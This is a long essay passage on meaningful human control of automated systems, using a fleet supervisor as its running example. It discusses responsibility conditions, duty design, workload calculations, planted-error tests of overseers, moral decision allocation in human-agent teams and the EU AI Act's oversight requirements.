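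Their account allows for people who are responsible but ineffective, such as the racist who supervises admissions software. It has more trouble with negligence. If Ana never looks at the camera feed, she doesn't know that a man is in danger, so she lacks epistemic access and, by the definition, is not responsible for failing to protect him. She is also not responsible if she accepted a sixteen-hour shift for the overtime pay and is asleep when he steps into the road. Most people would blame her in both cases. To agree with them, we have to expand the definition to include knowledge she should have had and control she gave up by an earlier choice. But then a sleeping supervisor who has always meant well can be responsible for an injury she was no use in preventing, so responsibility and fitting intentions no longer guarantee effectiveness.

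A supervisor can also prevent harm by luck. Ana might try to mute an alarm, press the stop button by mistake, and halt a vehicle just short of a child she hadn't seen. Sterz and colleagues would not call her effective. That seems right, because her employer needs someone who would also prevent the next accident.

A harder case is an operator who presses a button whenever a red light comes on, without knowing what the light means. If the light is accurate, she reliably reduces the risk and may count as effective, since Sterz and colleagues require only that she know enough to achieve her objectives. But if she once ignored the light and someone died, it would be harsh to blame her when nobody had told her that lives depended on her response. A person can therefore know enough to be useful without knowing enough to be fairly blamed. The four conditions are better suited to designing a job than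 to defining who is to blame.

### Matching responsibility to ability and authority

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, consider the whole arrangement of people and machines. From the tracking and tracing conditions they derive four properties, which they regard as necessary for meaningful human control but not sufficient:

1. *An explicit moral domain.* Engineers already specify an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a vehicle can work, such as certain roads and weather. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the question of where and how it ought to work. A hammer can serve as a weapon, but that is not an acceptable use of it. Ana's company might likewise keep its vehicles away from a school at closing time, even if they can drive there.
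2. *Compatible representations.* People and machines need matching pictures of the task, of each other's limits and of who is doing what. A car is in danger if its driver believes the software is in control while the software treats her as in control.
3. *Ability and authority to act on one's responsibility.* People need both the skill and resources to control the system and permission to do so.
4. *Links between the machine's actions and human decisions.* Someone who makes a morally important decision about the system should know that she is responsible for its effects. After an accident, investigators should be able to find the decisions that led to it, so the organisation has to record them.

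The match between responsibility, authority and ability matters most for a supervisor. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from earlier work by Flemisch and colleagues that a person's ability should be at least as great as her authority, and her authority at least as great as her responsibility. A driver may have the authority to take over from an automated car but lack the ability because the car warns her only at the last second. A manager may have the final say over whom to hire but only sign the software's list. In both cases, the manufacturer or employer has given the person authority she cannot properly use.

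The rule limits what an employer can demand of a supervisor, but a manager who sets the staffing and isn't held responsible for anything doesn't violate it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues address this case separately, holding that people who exert more control should carry more responsibility. The rule is also too strict as a general account of moral responsibility. If Ana's company lets only an engineer issue driving commands and a child is in a vehicle's path, Ana may have to issue one without permission. The rule is best read as a limit on the duties an employer may write into a job.

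### From harms to duties

A designer can turn these requirements into a sequence of five steps:

1. *Name the harms.* "An accident" is too vague. For each harm, the designer records where it could happen and how much time would pass between the first sign of danger and the injury.
2. *Assign each harm to whoever can prevent it.* This may be an engineer, a manager or the supervisor.
3. *Write the duty.* It should specify an action, the event that calls for it and a deadline.
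4. *Check the person.* She needs the power, time, knowledge and attention for this duty while she is also carrying out her others.
5. *Change the system or remove the duty.* If she lacks something she needs, the designer either provides it or gives the task to someone or something else, and then repeats the check.

The sequence begins with harms because an employer who begins with the supervisor's post is likely to leave her with every danger that nobody else has dealt with. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, finds a similar problem in an earlier framework for autonomous weapons, which includes only the operator even though many other people can influence what a weapon does.

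Precise duties also protect the supervisor. Calvert describes a proposal by Amoroso and Tamburrini to write rules for weapons in an "if–then" form. The "if" part covers what the weapon is doing, where and how, and the "then" part states what a person must do. A rule for Ana might be, "If a safely parked vehicle sends a rerouting request, choose a new route within ten minutes." An investigator can check whether she followed it. A duty to "ensure the safe operation of the fleet" doesn't specify an action, so her employer could cite it against her after any accident.

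Vague duties may be especially risky for someone who works with a machine. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies in which 1,801 participants judged morally serious mistakes where it was unclear how two team members shared responsibility. Participants assigned more responsibility to a human working with an AI system than to one working with another human, even when they imagined themselves in the team. The proposed explanation is that an AI system seems more constrained, and so less plausible as a moral agent. A written duty would remove some of the uncertainty in which the effect appeared, but the studies don't establish that it would remove the effect.

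If a supervisor no longer has a duty to prevent a particular harm, someone else has to prevent it, or the machine has to stay away from places where it could occur. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (Van Diggelen, 2023) suggests the second approach for armed land robots, which an army might use on open battlefields but not in cities, where civilians are more likely to be present. If neither is possible, the employer has to justify the remaining risk or not run the service.

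### Choices for each capacity

Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder a supervisor. Training is the only one they connect with all four of their conditions, and it is often cheaper than redesigning a machine. But training can't shorten the delay on a radio link or enable one person to watch twelve screens at once. Santoni de Sio and colleagues hold that designers should match a system to its users' technical and psychological capabilities, so they often have to change the machine as well as train its users.

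#### Power and time

An *automatic safe stop* lets a vehicle brake without waiting for Ana, so it can act in a fraction of a second and works when she is busy or asleep. However, stopping is not always safe, for example on a railway crossing or just in front of a lorry, and a stop that is too sensitive will cause needless delays. Ana also can't be responsible for a split-second decision the software makes without her, although the people who designed and tested the stop can be.

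Slower driving gives both Ana and the software more time. At half the speed, a vehicle takes twice as long to reach a person standing ahead of it. But deliveries will be late, and the extra time will not last if her manager can raise the speed whenever the service falls behind.

*Remote driving* helps when a vehicle has to move out of danger and a stop command is useless. But Ana has to understand the scene before she can steer safely, she needs regular practice, and she can't attend to the rest of the fleet while she drives.

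#### Knowledge

A supervisor can *judge a case before seeing the machine's output*. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees software's prediction that a defendant is likely to reoffend. The prediction makes the judge more likely to reach the same conclusion and to notice evidence that fits it. Judging the case first seems to reduce this effect, though people like the system less when they have to do so. It also takes extra time, so it suits a weekly review of near misses better than an emergency.

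*Preselection* means that software chooses which cases a person reviews. She can then spend more time on the difficult ones, but she won't see a mistake in a case the software has classed as safe. If she also reviews a random sample of those cases, she has some chance of discovering that the selection is faulty.

A third option is a *shortlist*. Using a method called conformal prediction, software proposes a set of answers that has at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, of containing the right one. If the set has one answer, the software acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. Sterz and colleagues report that this has improved accuracy in some tasks. But at 95%, the right answer may be missing in as many as one case in 20, and then the person cannot choose it. Restricting choice can also weaken people's sense of responsibility, as it did for the drone supervisors with a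 single option in the experiment by Faas and colleagues.

#### Attention

*Rotation* moves supervisors to other work before their attention declines. But each new supervisor has to learn what the vehicles are doing, and may not hear about a fault her predecessor noticed. An employer can reduce this risk by having the two overlap for a few minutes, though this requires more staff.

*Handover on request* removes the duty to watch continuously. Van Diggelen describes acting as a failsafe as dull and time-consuming, and proposes machines that manage their cooperation with people more actively, as a human teammate would. Ana's vehicles could request help when they needed it. But a vehicle can request help only with problems it detects, so someone still has to test for those it misses.

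#### Intentions

*Separate roles* prevent conflicts of interest. Sterz and colleagues imagine a hiring manager who must also ensure that the hiring software is fair. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite candidates who seem weaker, her two duties conflict. Ana would face a similar conflict if she also had to meet a target for punctual deliveries. Without the target, she may stop vehicles too readily because someone else bears the consequences of the delay. This is usually a less serious error than stopping them too late.

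A *protected right to refuse* lets Ana delay a shift or halt the fleet over a safety concern without losing pay. It gives her the authority to act on what she finds when she tests her commands. Some refusals will be unnecessary, and a worker might occasionally use the right to avoid an unpleasant shift. A manager might also punish her indirectly by giving her fewer hours. An employer should therefore check how often people use the right, because three years without a refusal may mean either that the fleet is very safe or that staff are afraid to refuse.

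### Dividing moral decisions

Some decisions require a moral judgement, such as which of two patients gets the last hospital bed. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, studied three ways of dividing such decisions between people and machines. Experienced ambulance nurses played a doctor in a simulated pandemic. They sent patients to intensive care, to a general ward or home, while beds ran short and the health of untreated patients declined.

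| Arrangement | Who decides | Expected advantage | Expected drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The nurse decides every case after seeing the machine's advice | She keeps full control | Her workload stays the same, and the advice may bias her |
| Divided work | The machine decides routine cases and passes morally sensitive ones to the nurse, who can change the division | She has more time for difficult cases | Checking the division takes time |
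| Supervised autonomy | The machine decides every case using values the nurse stated beforehand | Decisions are fast | She cannot follow them all |

The rules behind the autonomous machine show how hard it is to state one's values in advance. A patient started with 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average and 1 for mild. The nurse's answers to four questions, about age, profession, gender and family, could each add or subtract a quarter of a point. The machine assigned patients with at least 2.5 points to intensive care, and those with at least 1.5 but less than 2.5 to the ward.

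Suppose a nurse gives priority to people under 60, medical staff and parents. A severely ill retired teacher of 70 with no children scores 2.25 and goes to the ward. A doctor of 45 with children and only average symptoms scores 2.75 and goes to intensive care. The nurse may have meant her preferences only to break ties between equally ill patients. The experiment's rules were deliberately simple, but a person who instructs a more sophisticated machine may also fail to foresee how her instructions will combine.

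Dividing the work does not fully solve this problem, because the machine has to recognise that a decision is moral before it can pass it on. In the experiment, the machine passed on a decision when two patients had the same score and only one bed was available. Under that rule, it would have decided the cases of the teacher and the doctor itself.

The nurses felt in control of whether the team acted morally when the consequences appeared quickly, but felt less control and less responsibility when the consequences came much later. They made little use of the machine's explanations during the task, although they considered them useful afterwards. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that time pressure or too much trust in the machine may explain this. The study was exploratory and relied on interviews, so it is better evidence of how the nurses experienced the work than of which arrangement leads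 to the best decisions.

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) compared similar arrangements in a later triage experiment. In their version of divided work, participants chose which patients to hand to the machine. Participants who received advice or divided the work felt more engaged, could exercise more control and followed the ethical guidelines more closely. When the machine decided every case, participants reported a lower moral burden and found the collaboration less believable. Van den Bosch and colleagues point out that following guidelines is only weak evidence of control, since a team may comply by coincidence.

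*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) tested how many decisions firefighting robots should make themselves. In the experiment, 72 people searched a simulated burning office building with two robots, one more autonomous than the other. Decisions included whether to send in firefighters to rescue a badly injured victim. The robots used a model built from survey ratings to estimate how morally sensitive each decision was, then either made it themselves or passed it to the participant. Participants could also take decisions back from the robots. Some robots gave no explanation, some listed the features that influenced the allocation, and some described the possible consequences of the decision.

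Participants agreed more with the less autonomous robot, trusted it more on moral matters and had more meaningful human control over it. They disagreed more often and took back more decisions when the robots described possible consequences, especially when the decision was morally sensitive. This suggests that a supervisor is more likely to act on her responsibility if the machine describes the consequences to her. But the participants came from a university and the researchers' personal contacts, and most were between 25 and 34, so professional firefighters might behave differently. The finding that people prefer to be involved also doesn't establish that involving them saves more victims.

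In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024), five experts discussed what happens when a robot treats a moral decision as routine and the operator fails to take over. All five thought that such a miss indicates a lack of meaningful human control if the operator was overloaded. One said that the operator's capacity is then lower than their responsibility. Two thought that needless takeovers matter much less than misses. This is reasonable for a single decision, but needless takeovers also use up the operator's time, which can cause them to miss other decisions.

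The experts also discussed a method of scoring whether responsibility traces back to an operator. It rates four things in order: how much operational control people and machines exert, how involved the operator is, how well she can understand and work with the robot, and how well she understands her moral responsibility. A low score limits the scores after it. In one example, an overloaded operator gets 3, 3, 0 and 0, while an inexperienced one gets 3, 3, 2 and 2. The overloaded operator scores worse overall but may be easier to help, because her only weakness is keeping up with the robot.

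### How many vehicles Ana can handle

We can estimate whether Ana could keep up with her vehicles. Suppose each vehicle asks for help twice an hour and a request takes her 90 seconds on average. Twelve vehicles then make 24 requests an hour, which take 36 minutes of her time, so she is busy 60% of the time. If requests arrive at random, handling times follow an exponential distribution (most are short and a few are long) and she takes requests in order, the chance that a request waits longer than *t* seconds is:

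P(wait > *t*) = ρ · e^(−(1 − ρ)*t*/*s*)

Here ρ is the share of time she is busy and *s* is the average handling time in seconds. For twelve vehicles and a wait of 20 seconds, this gives 0.6 × e^(−0.4 × 20/90), or about 55%.

| Vehicles | Share of time busy | Average wait | Chance of waiting over 20 seconds | Requests waiting over 20 seconds in an eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60% | 135 seconds | 55% | 105 of 192 |
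| 4 | 20% | 23 seconds | 17% | 11 of 64 |
| 2 | 10% | 10 seconds | 8% | 3 of 32 |

Tripling the number of vehicles therefore makes the average wait six times as long. The model slightly overstates the problem because a vehicle waiting for help does not ask again, but understates it when many vehicles need help at once, as they might in heavy rain. The model also assumes that Ana never tires. If each vehicle asked more than about 3.3 times an hour, requests would arrive faster than she could handle them, and the queue would keep growing.

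Watching for dangers that the vehicles don't report is even less realistic. With twelve vehicles, Ana has 24 minutes an hour left after handling requests. If she spent all of it watching one feed at a time, she could watch each vehicle for two minutes an hour, so the chance that she was watching the right feed when someone stepped into the road would be about one in 30.

The answer to what she can fairly be responsible for therefore depends on how soon each duty needs her:

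| Duty | Time available | Can Ana carry it with twelve vehicles? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a vehicle when someone steps in front of it | A few seconds | No. The vehicle needs an automatic stop |
| Help a vehicle that is blocking a traffic lane | 20 seconds | No. The vehicle should pull over by itself, or more supervisors should share the requests |
| Help a vehicle that has parked safely | 10 minutes | Yes. About 4% of requests wait longer, but nobody is in danger |
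| Test the stop command and report faults | Before the shift | Yes, if she has paid time and can refuse to start |

The automatic stop would still be necessary if the fleet were reduced to two vehicles. Ana would still be busy with the other vehicle 5% of the time, and even when she was free, she might not respond in time to protect the pedestrian. She could interrupt other work for an emergency, but only after noticing it and understanding the scene.

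The automatic stop can add to the supervisor's workload. If it were so sensitive that each vehicle made one extra request an hour, Ana would be busy 90% of the time. The average wait would rise from just over two minutes to more than thirteen, and about 46% of requests would miss even the ten-minute deadline. Six needless takeovers an hour, at 90 seconds each, would also raise the chance of a wait over 20 seconds from 55% to 71%. Designers therefore have to recheck the supervisor's workload whenever they add a safety feature.

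Sharing requests can reduce waiting times more than dividing the fleet. If two supervisors take six vehicles each, about 26% of requests wait longer than 20 seconds. If they share requests from all twelve vehicles, about 10% do, because a request waits only when both supervisors are busy. But each may assume the other is handling a request. The software can prevent this by assigning each request to a named supervisor as soon as one is free and recording who accepted it.

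An employer can use these percentages to decide which duties to assign, but they don't determine who is to blame for a particular accident. If the log shows that Ana was free when a vehicle requested help and that she ignored the request to finish a film, she had the opportunity to act, however badly her employer designed the job. If she was helping another vehicle, she didn't have that opportunity, and the investigator should ask who gave her twelve vehicles to supervise.

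## Testing the role and what the law requires

A workload calculation can show that Ana has time for a duty, but not that she will notice what she is supposed to catch. Suppose her employer no longer makes her responsible for split-second dangers. She now reviews the new routes that the software proposes for parked vehicles and flags any that would lead a vehicle into danger, such as a route down a street closed for a school fair. Her employer has trained her for this, but to find out whether she can do it, he has to compare the routes she flags with those she should have flagged.

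### Hits, false alarms and thresholds

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that oversight is effective only if people reliably detect errors. They propose to study this with *signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to analyse decisions based on uncertain evidence. If Ana flags a dangerous route, that is a *hit*, and if she flags a safe one, that is a *false alarm*. Her *sensitivity* is how well she can tell dangerous routes from safe ones, and her *response threshold* is how much evidence of danger she needs before she flags a route. If she lowers her threshold, she gets more hits and more false alarms, but her sensitivity stays the same.

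The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares two people in a memory test. One has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, and the other has rates of 98% and 50%. The first gives more correct answers overall (84% against 74%) and the second has more hits, but d′ is about 2 for both. They differ only in their thresholds. A test that contains nothing but errors cannot reveal this, because someone who flags everything will get a perfect score.

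The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how much each kind of mistake costs. In the standard model, Ana should flag a route when the evidence is at least β times as likely for a dangerous route as for a safe one, where

β = (safe routes ÷ dangerous routes) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Suppose one route in 1,000 is dangerous, and Ana's employer treats a miss as 100 times worse than a needless delay. Then β is about 10. If her sensitivity is 2, she should let most doubtful routes through, and she will catch only 44% of the dangerous ones. If he treats a miss as 1,000 times worse, β falls to about 1, and she will catch 84% of the dangerous routes but also flag 16% of the safe ones. So when Ana misses a dangerous route, she may have the capacity her job requires and be applying the threshold her employer encouraged. If he complains about every delay, he is partly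 responsible for the dangerous routes she lets through.

Software can also shift the threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that two AI systems may lead to equally accurate decisions while changing how much evidence people require, and reports that experts can also be affected.

### A test with planted errors

Real errors may be too rare to test whether a supervisor can catch them, so an employer can plant some. Suppose Ana's employer mixes 20 dangerous routes into her ordinary work over several weeks, and a colleague makes sure that no vehicle follows them. Ana catches 14, or 70%.

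That result is too imprecise to show whether she catches about half of such errors or a large majority, since the 95% confidence interval, calculated by Wilson's method, runs from about 48% to 85%. If the job requires a rate of 80%, a supervisor who meets that standard exactly will still score 14 or lower out of 20 about one time in five. If she caught 70 of 100 planted errors, the interval would narrow to between 60% and 78%. Both intervals apply to real errors only if the planted ones are equally hard to spot.

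Airports have the most experience with this method. Their X-ray machines insert images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of passengers' bags, and record whether the security officer notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They measured *reliability*, the proportion of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between officers rather than chance. It reached 0.7 after about 100 images per officer, provided the images were hard enough that officers missed more than a tenth of them.

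Buser and colleagues regard 0.7 as enough for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. By the formula they use, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images and reaching 0.9 about 390. Ana's employer therefore shouldn't discipline her on the basis of a 20-image test.

The scores predicted how well officers detected real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle past them, so the planted images measured something relevant to the job. But the airport recorded only hits and misses for the planted images, so an officer with a high score may be good at spotting threats or may simply stop many bags.

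A small test can reveal more about a job than about any one person who does it. If ten supervisors each face 20 planted errors and together catch 140 of the 200, their employer has a fairly good estimate of what share of errors people in that job catch, but still knows little about each supervisor. The employer can also run the test twice, once with one vehicle and plenty of time and once late in an ordinary shift. If the group does well in the first test and badly in the second, its members have the skill, but their working conditions keep them from using it.

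### How planted errors affect attention and trust

People miss more targets when targets are rare. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, they become less willing to report a target, so hits and false alarms both fall. Planted errors might counteract this by making errors seem more common.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested the idea with 102 students who looked for a T among Ls. Only one real display in ten contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays that tested the students and then showed them the answer, the students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. In another experiment, students looked for a T or an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the added displays. Becker and colleagues conclude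 that planted targets help only if they closely resemble the real ones.

If the same is true of Ana, planting errors that involve closed streets will make her better at noticing closed streets, but not flooded underpasses. Her score will also overstate how well she does when nobody is testing her, so an employer who plants errors for a month and then stops cannot assume that her attention will stay at the level he measured.

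Planted errors also have to look real, because someone who learns to recognise unrealistic ones is getting better at spotting tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Buser and colleagues report that officers who rated 600 planted images found about a third of them unrealistic. In interviews, officers also mentioned weapons placed where they would be so easy to find that no terrorist would hide them there.

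The effect on trust is harder to predict. Ana may come to think the software is worse than it is and flag too many safe routes. She may also mistake a real danger for a test and respond less urgently, or resent her employer for trying to catch her out. He can reduce these risks by telling her that he plants errors, requiring the same response to every suspicious route, and telling her afterwards which errors he planted.

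### When a reliable machine deteriorates

A supervisor may also have to notice when a machine becomes less reliable. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this with 48 physicians, over a third of them final-year medical students. Each one classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers told them the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but its advice was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

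The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only 12.5% of them mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and only 37.5% did so when the researchers asked about changes.

Half of the physicians had to classify each sound themselves before seeing the advice. In the last block they were right in 52% of cases, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first, even though classifying first should have protected them. Their own initial classifications did not become significantly less accurate as the system failed, so they could still do the task alone and did worse by following the system's advice. Their confidence in their own judgement fell before their trust in the system did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the system's reported accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves.

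The collapse was faster and more complete than a hospital would normally see. In the last block, the researchers also mismatched the sound and the picture, so it is unclear which change had the greater effect. Still, the results show why a test needs a standard of comparison. In the later blocks, physicians with the failing system were more accurate than the system alone but less accurate than physicians working without it. A hospital that made only the first comparison could report successful oversight, even though its patients would have been better off without the system.

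### Measuring the human share

Another approach measures how much a person contributes to a system's decisions. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the human share of causal responsibility as

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

Here Z is the action that the human and the machine finally take, and Y is the machine's contribution, such as its recommendation. H(Z) is the *entropy* of the action, which measures our uncertainty about it beforehand. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the machine's contribution, and the model attributes this remainder to the human. The human share is 0 if the recommendation always determines the action and 1 if it gives no information about the action.

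Suppose a machine recommends each of two actions half the time, and the human departs from its recommendation in 2% of cases, evenly in both directions. Both actions are then equally common, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once we know the recommendation, the uncertainty that remains is

H(Z|Y) = −0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02 ≈ 0.14 bits

and the human share is about 14%.

Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon that classifies targets and an operator who has the final say. They assume that the operator is perfectly rational, knows how good the machine is and has her own source of information. If the machine's sensitivity is more than twice hers, her share falls below 20%, because the rational policy is usually to follow the machine. In the model, which ignores time, it makes no difference whether she must approve each attack or can only abort it. Douer and Meyer conclude that a policy of keeping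 humans in the loop can be misleading, since an operator may have the final say and hardly affect what happens.

The number is useful as a warning, but it cannot be used to tell good supervision from bad. The table again assumes a machine that recommends each action half the time.

| Reviewer | Human share |
|---|---|
| Checks every case carefully and always ends up agreeing | 0% |
| Approves everything without looking | 0% |
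| Always does the opposite of what the machine recommends | 0% |
| Departs in 2% of cases, each time correcting an error | 14% |
| Departs in 2% of cases, chosen at random | 14% |
| Ignores the machine and tosses a coin | 100% |

A careful reviewer scores zero if the machine makes no mistakes, and she could raise her score by disagreeing at random. Her score is also too low when mistakes are rare. If the machine makes one mistake in 10,000 cases that would be fatal, and she catches every one, she scores about 0.15% even though she has saved lives.

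Douer and Meyer can fairly reply that they meant to measure average causal influence, not care or blame, and that a reviewer who never changes anything has no such influence. But they also offer the measure as a guide to how meaningful human involvement is, on the premise that meaningful involvement requires some causal responsibility. The careful reviewer is a problem for that premise because she would have stopped a bad decision if there had been one, which is what we want from a supervisor.

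A planted-error test can show whether a reviewer who rarely overrides the machine is checking its work. If she catches most of the planted errors, she is probably supervising a good machine well. If she misses most of them, she is a rubber stamp, and anyone who blames her for the machine's mistakes is using her as a moral crumple zone.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Many governments require human oversight of the algorithms they use without testing whether people can provide it. Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such rules do harm. His argument runs roughly as follows:

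1. The rules assume that people can judge an algorithm's output, notice when it is wrong and override it appropriately.
2. Research suggests that people mostly cannot do this reliably. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and may trust a faulty system more when it explains itself.
3. So the rules do not provide the protection they promise.
4. They nevertheless make it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm, because officials can answer every objection by saying that a human makes the final decision.
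5. When something goes wrong, the blame shifts from the agency and the vendor to the person who was supposed to be overseeing the algorithm.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, accept much of the second step, including that institutions use machines for tasks that machines do better than people, then ask people to check the results. They are more hopeful about the remedy. If researchers can find out why people miss errors, designers can change the task, and meanwhile an extra safeguard seems better than none. Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence on human oversight as mixed, which is a reason to ask when oversight works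 rather than dismiss it.

Oversight also serves purposes other than catching errors, and Corrêa and colleagues mention accountability and empathy. A teacher who talks to a failing student may learn that he is looking after his siblings, and extend a deadline that software would have enforced. This is a good reason to keep the teacher, but only if she has the time to ask and the authority to depart from the software's decision. Green's objection applies again if the school just assumes she has both.

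The two sides disagree about what an agency should do while the evidence is missing. An extra safeguard is harmless if no one relies on it, but if a city buys less accurate software because a clerk will check its decisions, and the clerk catches few errors, the safeguard has made people worse off. Green's proposal can also do harm, because delay hurts people when the algorithm would have been better than the officials it replaces. A reasonable compromise is to let an agency go ahead without evidence about the supervisor if the system would be acceptable without one. If the case for using the system depends on the supervisor catching errors, the agency should first show that the supervisor can catch them.

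### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including many of those used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. The EU regulates road vehicles largely under separate rules, so a recruiter who checks software's ranking of job applicants is a better example than Ana. The company that developed the software is the *provider*, and the recruiter's employer is the *deployer*.

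Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The table compares these duties with what a supervisor needs.

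| Need | What the articles require | Who has the duty | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A means of intervening | She can disregard or override an output, and halt the system safely | Provider | How quickly the means must work |
| Authority | She has the authority to carry out the oversight | Deployer | Protection from pressure not to use it |
| Time | Nothing explicit | Nobody explicitly | How long she has for each case |
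| Knowledge | She can understand the system's capacities and limits and interpret its output | Provider through design; deployer through competence and training | What she must know about the local situation |
| Attention | She can remain aware of automation bias | Provider through design; deployer through training and support | Workload, breaks and length of shift |

The Act is strongest on knowledge and the means of intervening, and weakest on time and attention. Corrêa and colleagues criticise it for not requiring that overseers have enough time. Neither article expressly stops an employer from giving a trained recruiter 400 applications to check in one afternoon. Guidance or a court ruling could establish that "necessary support" includes time and rest, but an employer can't be sure of this from the wording alone.

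The duties in these articles fall on the provider and the deployer, and neither article makes the recruiter herself responsible for the quality of oversight. However, the Act does not settle who is liable for harm, and her employer may still give her a duty by contract. Corrêa and colleagues fear that too much of the burden will fall on her without explicit requirements for how an organisation arranges the work.

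Corrêa and colleagues also find that the provider decides most of the technical measures but may know little about where and how the deployer will use the system. For example, an employer may want recruiters to read each application before they see its ranking, but they can't if the provider's software always displays the ranking first. The Act requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, but Corrêa and colleagues think providers and deployers should also have to cooperate before the first use.

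None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

In 2025, standards bodies were still drafting technical standards on oversight, and Corrêa and colleagues still expected guidelines from the European Commission. The EU's data protection authority, the EDPS (2025), has published its own interpretation, though it is not official guidance on Article 14. Under this interpretation, oversight is effective if human involvement has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", which is a demanding standard because an employer can meet it only by showing that outcomes improve.

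### Why compliance is hard to test

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether an organisation complies. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm, for example, that the overseer has had adequate training and that there is a stop button. This is cheap, but Ana's disconnected button might have passed. Researchers could instead observe overseers at work and measure whether they detect errors, intervene when necessary and override the right outputs. This would provide real evidence, but it is expensive and requires expertise that small companies rarely have.

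Observing people at work also has limits. A result from one hospital may not apply to another, and may be out of date once the software or staff change. Nobody has established how often an organisation should repeat the test. Some of the Act's requirements also concern states of mind, such as awareness of one's own tendency to trust a machine too much, and a recruiter can define automation bias and still defer to every ranking.

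Testers sometimes have no agreed right answer to test people against. A tester who plants an unfair ranking must first decide what makes it unfair, and some definitions of fairness are incompatible. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) imagine a provider that sets minimum selection rates for minority groups as its fairness standard, and ask whether the deployer's overseer is bound by it. If she rejects that standard, an auditor might count her sound judgement as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier also think that expert testimony is, for now, the only workable way to prove that automation bias affected a decision in a legal dispute.

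Without concrete standards, careful companies can't be sure they comply, and careless ones can later defend almost any arrangement as the best available. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest using a checklist, then an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear result.

The choice of method could also depend on what the auditor wants to know. A technician can check in a minute whether a stop command works, and an auditor can calculate from the logs how long a recruiter spends on each application. Testing whether the recruiter notices wrong rankings requires both planted errors and correct cases, probably far more than 20 of each. If the test is about fairness, the provider and the deployer should first write down which standard of fairness she should apply, because otherwise a bad score may mean only that she and the tester disagree about the standard.
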